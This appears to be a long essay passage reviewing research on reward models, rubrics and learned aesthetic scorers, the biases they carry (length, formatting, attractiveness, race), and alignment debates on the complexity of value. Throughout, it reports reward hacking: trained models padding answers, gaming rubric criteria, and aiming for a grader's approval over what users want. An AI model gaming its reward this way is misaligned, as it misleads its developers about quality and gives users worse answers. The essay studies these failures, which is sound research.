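Developers can also write their beliefs about quality directly into a rubric, a checklist that a language model uses to judge each output during training. The reward is usually the weight of the criteria an output meets divided by the total weight. Suppose a rubric for stories gives three points for an ending that follows from the characters, and one point each for a metaphor, a sensory detail, varied sentence lengths and an opening in the middle of the action. A story that has all four devices but fails the ending criterion gets 4/7, or 57%, while a story that meets only the ending criterion gets 3/7, or 43%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of adding up criteria, since a model can make up for missing a critical one by meeting several easy ones.

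The most detailed experiments on rubrics involve medicine and science rather than art, but the training method is the same. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions, with a cheap language model as the judge. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Each score was the share of criteria met, weighted by importance. The training judge's score rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. A fixed difference in strictness can't explain these declines, because the two judges' scores would then have risen together.

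A rubric can fail because the judge applies it badly or because it leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes. Three stronger judges checked criteria that the training judge had marked as newly met by the model. With a weak training judge, the share of this new credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. A typical mistake was crediting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. With a better training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

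The better judge could not correct flaws in the rubric itself. When the three strong judges compared answers using the rubric, they chose the trained model over the original on 85.8% of medical questions. When they compared the same answers without the rubric, they chose the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

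Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to rewarding an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% to avoiding faults or checking whether a claim was true. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should mention, but nobody can list every way it might be long-winded or misleading. Rubrics for stories probably have the same imbalance, since writing advice also tends to name devices to use. The judges in these comparisons were all AI models, so the results don't show how much worse people would have found the answers.

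Some judges even give high scores for generic assurances or safety advice when the content that the criterion asks for is missing. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes this as "vacuous credit".

### Influences that raters don't notice

Better guidelines would not help with features that influence raters without their noticing, as the position of the stockings influenced Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, found such a feature in pictures of faces. They asked 47 people to rank faces in sets of four and told them the faces were AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by aesthetic preference, and everyone then rated each face for attractiveness.

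The researchers compared only the two real photographs in each set, to keep image quality roughly constant. Participants tended to give a higher rank to the face they found more attractive, even when the question was about fidelity (p = 0.0018). The effect was stronger when the question was about aesthetic preference (p = 0.028 for the difference). Attractiveness may be a good reason to prefer a picture, but letting it affect a judgment of fidelity is an error.

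Mannering and colleagues then simulated a leaderboard from these rankings, using Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a gap in points predicts how often one side wins. They matched the less attractive real faces against the more attractive AI-generated ones. The AI-generated faces finished 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were the more attractive ones, they led by only 12 points. Asking about fidelity did little to reduce the AI-generated faces' lead, which was 117 points under that instruction and 131 under the other.

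The simulation shows only what could happen on a leaderboard, because the researchers chose the faces to make the contrast large. People also rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so some may have called a face attractive because they had just placed it first.

Reward models trained on human preferences show a similar bias. The researchers used a program to alter 40 features of 100 faces, one at a time, and measured the correlation between the strength of each change and each reward model's score. "Attractive" had the highest correlation in four of the five preference models: HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). In ImageReward it came fourth, at 0.30. These figures could be too high, because an edit that makes a face more attractive may also change its age or the picture quality. On unedited photographs, the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's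 score was 0.35.

A correlation of this size matters much more when a developer selects images by score. Among images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, HPSv3's score and predicted attractiveness correlated at 0.33. If both follow bell curves and a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 100 faces, that face will typically have higher predicted attractiveness than about 80% of the original faces, even if nobody meant to select for attractiveness.

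Stronger optimisation can override an explicit request. Mannering and colleagues asked image generators for "a photo of an unattractive face", then adjusted each picture's random starting noise over 20 steps to raise its HPSv2.1 score. The predicted attractiveness of one generator's faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller test of 300 pictures from the same generator, 61 faces changed from male to female and three changed from female to male.

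### Long answers and bold type

Length and formatting play a similar role in text. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common way for a model to raise its score without improving its answers. Models learn to repeat statements and add elaborate formatting and empty phrases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists five stylistic features that can distort scores, including the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and pieces of bold text.

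*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured such biases in reward models and in language models used as judges. The models favoured the more structured response 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. Their choices differed from those of most human raters in 39.4% of cases across all the features tested, and in more than half of the cases involving vague or jargon-filled responses.

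Reward models often conflict with most raters' preferences, so part of their bias must come from something other than a weakness those raters share. One possible source is the training data, where a feature like structure may be more common in the preferred responses even though raters chose them for other reasons.

The bias can also reverse. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on maths answers, which can be made longer without becoming wrong. An older model gave wordier answers higher scores, while some of the best newer ones overcorrected and gave them lower scores. A developer who switches to a newer reward model may therefore get answers that are too short instead of padded.

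### Features that come with the sample

A reward model can learn a feature even if raters don't respond to it. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor scores images from 1 to 10, and developers used it to choose training images for early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the predictor's origins and tested it on large collections of art.

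About 60% of the predictor's training images were photographs entered in themed contests on an English-language website, where people voted on them. Contests on negative themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. The predictor received the average scores without the themes, so it could learn to give frightening images lower scores even if voters only meant to compare frightening photographs with each other. Another 34% were AI-generated images with one or two ratings each, and the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of those ratings. The rest were logos, rated by 18 people.

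Many developers treat a score of 6.5 as the mark of a high-quality image. Taylor and colleagues applied this threshold to about 81,000 works from the online encyclopedia WikiArt:

| Genre | Works | Median score | Works scoring 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscape | 4,602 | 5.97 | 539 |
| Landscape | 13,358 | 5.87 | 505 |
| Illustration | 1,902 | 5.36 | 11 |
| Abstract painting | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0 |

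The median cityscape scored one point higher than the median abstract painting, but 12% of cityscapes passed the threshold and no abstract paintings did. The threshold kept 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted street scenes, but only one of 762 by Picasso. Of about 249,000 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, 177 passed, none from its collections of African, Islamic or Egyptian art.

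Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor gives realistic images higher scores because its training data were mostly photographs. The number of photographs can't explain this alone, since the predictor learns to score a feature higher only if it goes with higher ratings. Raters must also have rated photographs higher than the other images, or realistic photographs higher than unusual ones. Abstract art could also have scored low because it was unfamiliar.

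The predictor that Mannering's study used as a control had been trained on ratings of how much people liked images, although the study chose it because it supposedly had no training on human preferences. Its scores did not follow attractiveness especially closely, so training on human taste does not always bias scores toward attractiveness.

### Do image scorers favour demographic groups?

Taylor and colleagues also found that web images passed the 6.5 threshold more often than chance would predict when their captions mentioned women, and less often when their captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people.

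Abdel Magid and colleagues found larger effects when they optimised scores. They started with pictures of people from several racial groups, paired them with neutral captions such as "a photo of a doctor", and adjusted the starting noise to raise the score. Afterwards, a program classified as White 89.2% of the people who had not looked White at first when the scorer was HPS, and 76.1% when it was ImageReward. In a separate test, PickScore raised the share of sexualised images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

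Some of this probably reflects which images are common rather than what raters like. When a caption named an occupation, the scorers tended to rate faces higher if they matched the gender of most people in that job. Optimising for CLIP, which had no preference training, also made 36.2% of the people who had not looked White look White. But the figures for HPS and ImageReward were much higher, so their training on preferences may have added to the effect.

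An August audit, *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026), seems at first to contradict these findings. Xu slightly lightened or darkened only the skin in 210 real photographs of faces. On average, the LAION predictor and PickScore scored the originals higher than either the lighter or the darker versions. Scores fell by about as much when Xu changed the lightness of the background instead. These two scorers therefore seem to penalise departures from the original picture, not a particular skin tone. The pattern was not clear for HPSv2 or ImageReward.

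Xu also shows that AI-generated test images can mislead. On generated faces, the LAION predictor appeared to strongly favor darker skin. On real faces, it favored lighter skin, and the effect was less than a sixth as strong. Generated images of people with different skin tones may also differ in lighting or composition, which may affect the scores.

However, Xu says the results neither confirm nor refute Abdel Magid's. Skin lightness is only one of the cues people use to judge race. Xu also compared each photograph only with altered copies of itself, so the test could not detect whether a scorer rates unaltered photographs of one group lower than those of another. The results do make a simple preference for lighter or darker skin less likely in two of the scorers.

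### Is a scorer of average taste doing its job?

A developer could argue that these scorers are supposed to measure what most people like. Most people do prefer bright, sharp pictures and attractive faces, so on this view a low score for *The Scream* is not a fault. Guo and colleagues partly agree. They accept that populations have an average taste, and they attribute the scorers' behaviour to the scorers' objectives, not to a technical failure.

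The defence works best for a scorer that rates images without the request and is presented only as a model of its raters' taste. It does not show that the LAION predictor measures average taste, because a few hundred volunteers and the members of one photography website don't represent people in general. The defence also fails when the scorer is supposed to measure fidelity to the request, because a bonus for attractive faces is then a mistake no matter how many people make it.

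Reward models that take a caption are supposed to measure how well an image fits it. When someone asks for an angry face and HPSv3 gives the happy one a higher score, that score isn't justified even if most people prefer happy faces, because this person asked for something else. Averaging over raters already hides unusual tastes, and here the score also goes against a preference the person has stated.

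Developers may still want pictures that please most people when nobody asks for anything unusual. Guo and colleagues argue that a generator can do this without ignoring other requests, and their results support the claim. Google's generator Nano Banana averaged 12.1 on HPSv3 with ordinary captions. When captions specified bad qualities, its average fell by 9.4 points, the largest drop of any generator they tested. It could evidently make conventionally attractive pictures, as well as unattractive ones on request.

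### Which remedies work?

Developers can try to keep a bias out of the data. Mannering and colleagues recommend asking raters about fidelity instead of aesthetic preference, though in their study this reduced the effect of attractiveness but did not eliminate it. They also point to ImageReward, the least biased of the five preference models. Its raters described each image and scored several qualities before ranking, which may have made them look more carefully, but nobody has tested whether this explains the lower bias.

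Another approach is to add examples that separate a feature from quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports that further training on such examples produced modest gains, reducing the reward models' average conflict with human judgments by 6.9% and the skew in their preferences by 10.6%. Such examples can also be used for testing. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test made up of chatbot comparisons in which the response people rejected was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that favors longer, more formatted responses will do badly on it.

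Adjusting the score afterwards is cheaper. Mannering and colleagues had a program estimate how attractive each face was, then added a correction to the reward model's score:

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

S is the original score, A is the estimated attractiveness and Ŝ is the adjusted score. They chose β₀ and β₁ so that Ŝ would contain as little information about A as possible while staying close to S. For HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, this lowered the score's correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. Under the same assumptions as before, the typical winner among 100 faces would be more attractive than about 59% of the original faces, down from 80%.

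This is a large improvement for two numbers, but the same program supplied the estimates for both the correction and the test. The researchers did not check whether the adjusted score better matched people's judgments of image quality, or whether it remained reliable when a generator was optimised against it. A generator might learn to make faces that people find attractive but the program rates low.

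Correcting one feature can also make others more important. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that remedies aimed at a single bias shift optimisation pressure elsewhere. If a developer removes the bonus for length, for example, a model may use more headings and bold type. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that combining several scorers only partly solved the problem for image generators. A bad output then had to score well on all of them, but the generators still produced pictures with visible defects. Adding a small reward model trained to penalise such defects made the images more realistic.

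Yang and colleagues ignored a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no single trick would always earn points. This raised the average score the stronger judge gave over the last third of training from 28.2% to as much as 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Scores still declined, though more slowly. With half the criteria ignored, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak.

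Stopping training when the score peaked would have worked better than the remedy. Without any change to the rubric, the science score peaked at 67.5%, ten points above its average late in training with the remedy. The peak is hard to recognise, since the training judge's score keeps rising and stronger judges are expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without it. In all four of their main experiments, this gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked.

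But those judges were using the rubric too. A developer can use the signal to detect when a model has stopped getting better at meeting the criteria, but would not have learned from it that the same judges preferred the original model's answers when they weren't using the rubric.

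## Do findings about taste carry over to other human values?

Developers train reward models on people's judgments of what is honest, fair or worth the risk, just as they do on judgments of style. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, have argued for years about whether such values are compressible.

### The case that values don't compress

The LessWrong wiki page *Complexity of value* defines the term as the thesis that what people care about can't be summed up in a few simple rules. A related thesis, fragility of value, is that losing even a small part of those rules could lead to results most people would find unacceptable. Similarly, dialing a friend's number with one of its ten digits wrong does not reach someone 90% like the friend. A future that kept every human value except novelty might consist of people replaying one perfect experience forever.

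*Complexity of value*, an article of the same title by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, limits the first thesis to an AI that can't learn anything more from people once its makers finish it. He holds that such an AI would act badly unless its makers had written a large amount of data into its preferences. The claim doesn't cover a system that keeps collecting human judgments.

The complexity and fragility theses are independent. A ten-digit phone number takes only 33 bits, but one wrong digit makes it useless, while a photograph takes millions of bits and looks much the same without any one pixel. The evidence that a few numbers describe much of a person's taste is therefore relevant mainly to complexity and only slightly to fragility. Overoptimised reward models are closer to what fragility predicts, since optimising for a score that fits ordinary drafts well can still produce drafts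 that nobody wants to read.

### Learning a value without writing it down

The blog post *But exactly how complex and fragile* questions whether the usual illustrations that human values are complex and fragile prove much, because they involve a person writing down values by hand and forgetting something. By comparison, human faces built from a description in words would look monstrous, but programs trained on photographs generate convincing ones. This is a fair reply to the claim that values are complex, but a weaker reply to the claim that they are fragile, because a program that generates typical faces isn't searching for the face with the highest possible score.

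John Wentworth's essay *Alignment by Default* (2020) explains why a program might learn a concept of human values without being told to look for it. He proposes that some concepts are natural abstractions, summaries so useful for prediction that many different learners would arrive at them. His rough test is whether people can learn a concept from a few examples without a definition, as they can with "tree", and he thinks human values pass. If he is right, a program that learns to predict enough data about people would form the concept by itself, and a few labelled examples could then identify it.

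Conwell's readouts work much this way, since people's ratings were needed only to set weights on features the networks already had. But those networks did not seem to contain a single concept of beauty. Private taste fits the argument even less well, since a program is unlikely to form a separate concept for one woman's preference for unbalanced patterns.

Wentworth also argues that because the labels record what people approved of, mistakes included, "whatever people approve of" may fit them better than "what is good". A reward model that gives points for length is a small-scale example of learning the first instead of the second.

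Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) uses GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable language model, as a test case for the argument. Barnett points out that GPT-4 answers ethical questions sensibly and usually does what people mean instead of what they literally say. He concludes that human values are hard to write down, but that getting a usable function that tells good outcomes from bad ones is much easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had suggested. His standard is the judgment of an ordinary person, not what humanity would conclude after long reflection.

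One commenter on the post framed the disagreement in terms of description length, arguing that if a program can call GPT-4 and ask what is good, the instruction that points to human values takes very few bits. Another replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short. A third objected that the person on the phone would lack the context of the decision, whereas a language model built into the system would have it. The same question of whether to count the model as part of the description applies to Conwell's readouts, which are short only for a learner who already has the network. A short instruction reduces what a learner must be told about human values if the model it points to is reliable in the situations that matter, but its length is not evidence of the model's reliability.

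### Predicting a value and pursuing it

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of. He thinks the hard part is shaping what the system prefers. An art dealer may know which paintings a client will love without sharing the client's taste, and use that knowledge to overcharge. Similarly, a language model may be able to explain that a story is padded and still write padded stories because its training rewarded length.

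The correlations in the earlier sections measure how well a system predicts human judgments, so none of them shows that the system wants what people want. But this distinction is hard to apply to a particular model, and another commenter asked how anyone could know that a language model only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also says that the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. It may not know what the user wants, or it may know and aim for the grader's approval instead. Because either would produce the same disappointing answers, they may not be evidence against Barnett's prediction that models would only get better at working out what users want.

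### Which part is the preference?

The same ambiguity applies to people, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that watching them can't remove it. They write a person's behaviour as

p(R) = π

Here π, the policy, is what the person would do in every possible situation. R is a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner p turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The learner knows π perfectly and has to work out p and R.

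Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the behaviour. So without assumptions about how people make mistakes, their behaviour is compatible with any preferences.

The usual remedy for this kind of problem is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair (p, R), and found that three absurd explanations come out among the simplest:

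- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and never makes a mistake.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always picks the worst option.

A short instruction, "apply p to R", turns any pair that explains the behaviour into π, so no pair can be much shorter than π. Each absurd pair consists of π and a few extra lines of code, so none can be much longer than the shortest pair. The same reasoning shows that any sensible explanation has an opposite of about the same length, which reverses the sign of everything the person wants and assumes that they choose the worst option instead of the best. Both explanations produce the same behaviour.

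The theorem holds only for programming languages in which these few operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible split is considerably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to contain a great deal of detail about bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of their preferences would have to specify how strong the effect is for each product.

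The problem is worse for taste than for many other choices. Suppose a woman choosing her favourite rectangle picks 1.6:1 from a range of 1:1 to 2.2:1, but picks 2.1:1 from a range of 1.6:1 to 3.6:1, although 1.6:1 is still on offer. Her choice always falls halfway between 1.6:1 and the middle of the range, so a learner can predict every choice from that one short rule.

Someone choosing among rectangles may like 1.6:1 best but be drawn towards the middle of whatever range she is shown. In that case the range effect is a bias, and a builder making her a window should ignore it. Or she may like a shape partly for how it compares with its neighbours. Then her choice was not a mistake, and the builder should take the other windows in the street into account. Fechner's observation that the same form can please or displease depending on the forms near it supports the second reading. But observing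 more of her choices can't settle the matter, because both accounts predict the same ones. A lost game can show that a chess player blundered, but there is no similar outcome to show whether she chose the wrong rectangle.

The same question comes up in the jam experiment, where students who wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking the jams moved away from the experts' ratings. Writing down reasons may have distorted their taste, or it may have brought up something they cared about. In the later experiment with posters, Wilson and colleagues judged people's choices by how satisfied they were a few weeks afterwards. That is sensible, but it assumes that the later, less analytical judgment is the true one.

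Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. People share some of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. The Bradley-Terry formula also contains one, because it treats a person's departures from their preferences as random noise. If raters consistently choose longer drafts, a model trained with this formula has to treat length as something they want. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most use preferences as a stand-in for values and never define values, so these assumptions often go unstated.

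The theorem starts with a learner that already predicts aesthetic judgments perfectly, so it does not make them any less compressible. Developers can rule out the mirror image, in which people choose what they dislike, by assuming that people usually choose what they like. It is still uncertain which of the smaller regularities in people's choices a program should copy and which it should correct.

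### How much do moral judgments vary?

The best-known data on moral judgments come from the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Website visitors from 233 countries and territories made almost 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare when it could not avoid killing someone. The scenarios differed in nine features, including the number, age, sex and social status of the people at risk.

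The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones, so the rule "spare the young" would correctly predict about three in four of those choices, much better than the 61% for curves or the 53% for the golden ratio. But the comparison favors moral judgments, because these dilemmas were designed to highlight one difference at a time, while two photographs differ in many ways.

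Countries fell into three broad groups, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The groups differed mainly in how strong their preferences were. The preference for the young, for example, was much weaker in the Eastern group and stronger in the Southern one.

Later studies found the same mixture of common patterns and local differences. In 2020, Awad and colleagues reported how 70,000 people in 42 countries judged versions of the trolley problem, in which one death would save five people. On average, 81% approved of diverting a runaway trolley onto a track where it would kill one person, but 51% approved of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. Diverting the trolley had more approval across countries, though the percentages varied a good deal. Bence Bago and colleagues (2022) studied 27,502 people in 45 countries and found that people in all three groups were less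 willing to accept a sacrifice that required physical force.

As with the surveys of music and shapes, nearly everyone who took part had internet access, and the Moral Machine's visitors were mostly young, educated men. The website also didn't let them say that a car should treat two groups equally. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray showed in 2020 that most people chose that option when it was available, so a learner trained on the Moral Machine's data would overestimate how much people want cars to discriminate by sex or status.

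Participants in these studies didn't judge the same dilemmas twice, so the results can't be used to separate private moral views from noise, as Leder's study did for art. They therefore don't show whether a person's moral judgments are more or less predictable than their taste in paintings.

### Where morality differs from taste

People expect moral judgments to rest on reasons. In Cova's survey, only 7% of people said that just one side could be correct in a disagreement about beauty. By contrast, Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley found in 2008 that participants considered many moral claims almost as objective as factual ones, and much more objective than matters of taste.

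The reasons people give may still not be what caused their verdicts. In a 2012 experiment by Lars Hall and colleagues, 160 people rated moral statements in a survey, and a trick with the paper then reversed the meaning of two of the statements. When asked to explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said. A developer who asks people for their moral reasons therefore has much the same problem as one who asks why they like a face.

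People also expect moral judgments to be consistent. A woman can love one seascape and dislike a similar one without having to explain why. But if she thinks it was wrong for one man to break a promise and fine for another, people will ask her what the difference was, and if she can't find one, she is under pressure to change one of her judgments. Over time this should make moral judgments easier to compress, because it removes exceptions that no rule explains. The pressure is limited, though. Many people continue to approve of diverting a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but condemn pushing one person in front of it to save five. Philosophers still disagree about which difference between the cases justifies this.

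Finally, moral judgments affect people other than the judge. A gallery that follows average taste bores some of its visitors, but a car that follows average moral preferences could kill someone because of them. Visitors to the Moral Machine tended to spare people of higher social status, so a program that fitted their choices accurately would learn to do the same. In 2017, the German government's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out choosing victims by personal features such as age or sex. A developer who accepts that rule has to override part of what the data predict, which will lower the program's measured accuracy on new choices.

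### When experts judge research

Expert judgment lies somewhere between taste and fact. Researchers often speak of "research taste", meaning a sense of which projects are worth doing. In August 2026 Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton released *TASTE*, the AI Safety Taste Evaluation, which tests whether a language model can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. It is unrelated to the dataset of designers' judgments with the same name.

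The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers reading the proposals for each question. Each researcher first scored alone, then discussed disagreements with a partner, revised their scores, and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

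| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before any filtering, the experts agreed barely more often than chance, like the readers who compared stories and agreed 52% of the time. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Agreement rose only for judgments that researchers were strongly confident about afterwards, which made up fewer than a fifth of the total. Discussion may have helped people recognise when they had good grounds for a verdict. But the rise from 59% to 68% is based on 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after, so it could easily be due to chance.

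Baig and colleagues then kept only strongly confident judgments in which the two scores differed by at least two points. For proposals that answered different questions, this raised agreement from 64% to 79%. After they limited how often any one proposal could appear, 92 pairs remained, with an estimated agreement of 77%. This figure applies only to the clearest cases, not to research proposals in general.

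The recorded discussions suggest why the experts disagreed. A language model sorted the causes, and in 37% of cases the problem was a misreading, a confusing text, an ambiguous question or ignorance of earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Only 21% came from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty, which is the nearest equivalent of private taste. The remaining 19% had other causes. Much of the disagreement could therefore shrink if people read more carefully or ran experiments, whereas it is hard to imagine an experiment that would settle whether a Monet is better than a funny cat.

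Language models did much worse than the researchers on the 92 pairs. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, narrowly above chance, and the lowest scored about 41%. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the ranking of the models means little.

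Part of the failure seems to come from the models judging the wrong thing. The researchers had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models saw the same instructions but favoured proposals that answered the question closely. According to the summary of *TASTE*, Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions. Its overall accuracy was 60%, so it must have been right on only about four of the other 18. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs, or about three pairs.

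Models do far better when experiments decide what counts as good judgment. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design a series of experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, while a separate program wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing for its experiments as the best human expert to reach the same score, though this estimate is rough, with a range of 1.15 to 4.37 times the expert's efficiency. Opus 5.5 wasn't among the models in the August test of research proposals, so a better model may explain some of the contrast. Another reason is that a model can learn from the result of an experiment but has nothing to check its opinion against when it judges a proposal on paper.

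Choosing what to study seems to be harder for models than designing the study. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist, and found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) seems to have found the reverse, since the models' proposals matched those of human researchers in broad direction but fell far behind in concrete approach. But the two tests used different standards. *IdeaTaste* scored more than 90,000 proposals by how closely they resembled what researchers went on to publish in 2026, so a model would have lost points for an original and better idea, just as a person with unusual taste looks like a poor judge when the crowd's average counts as the right answer.
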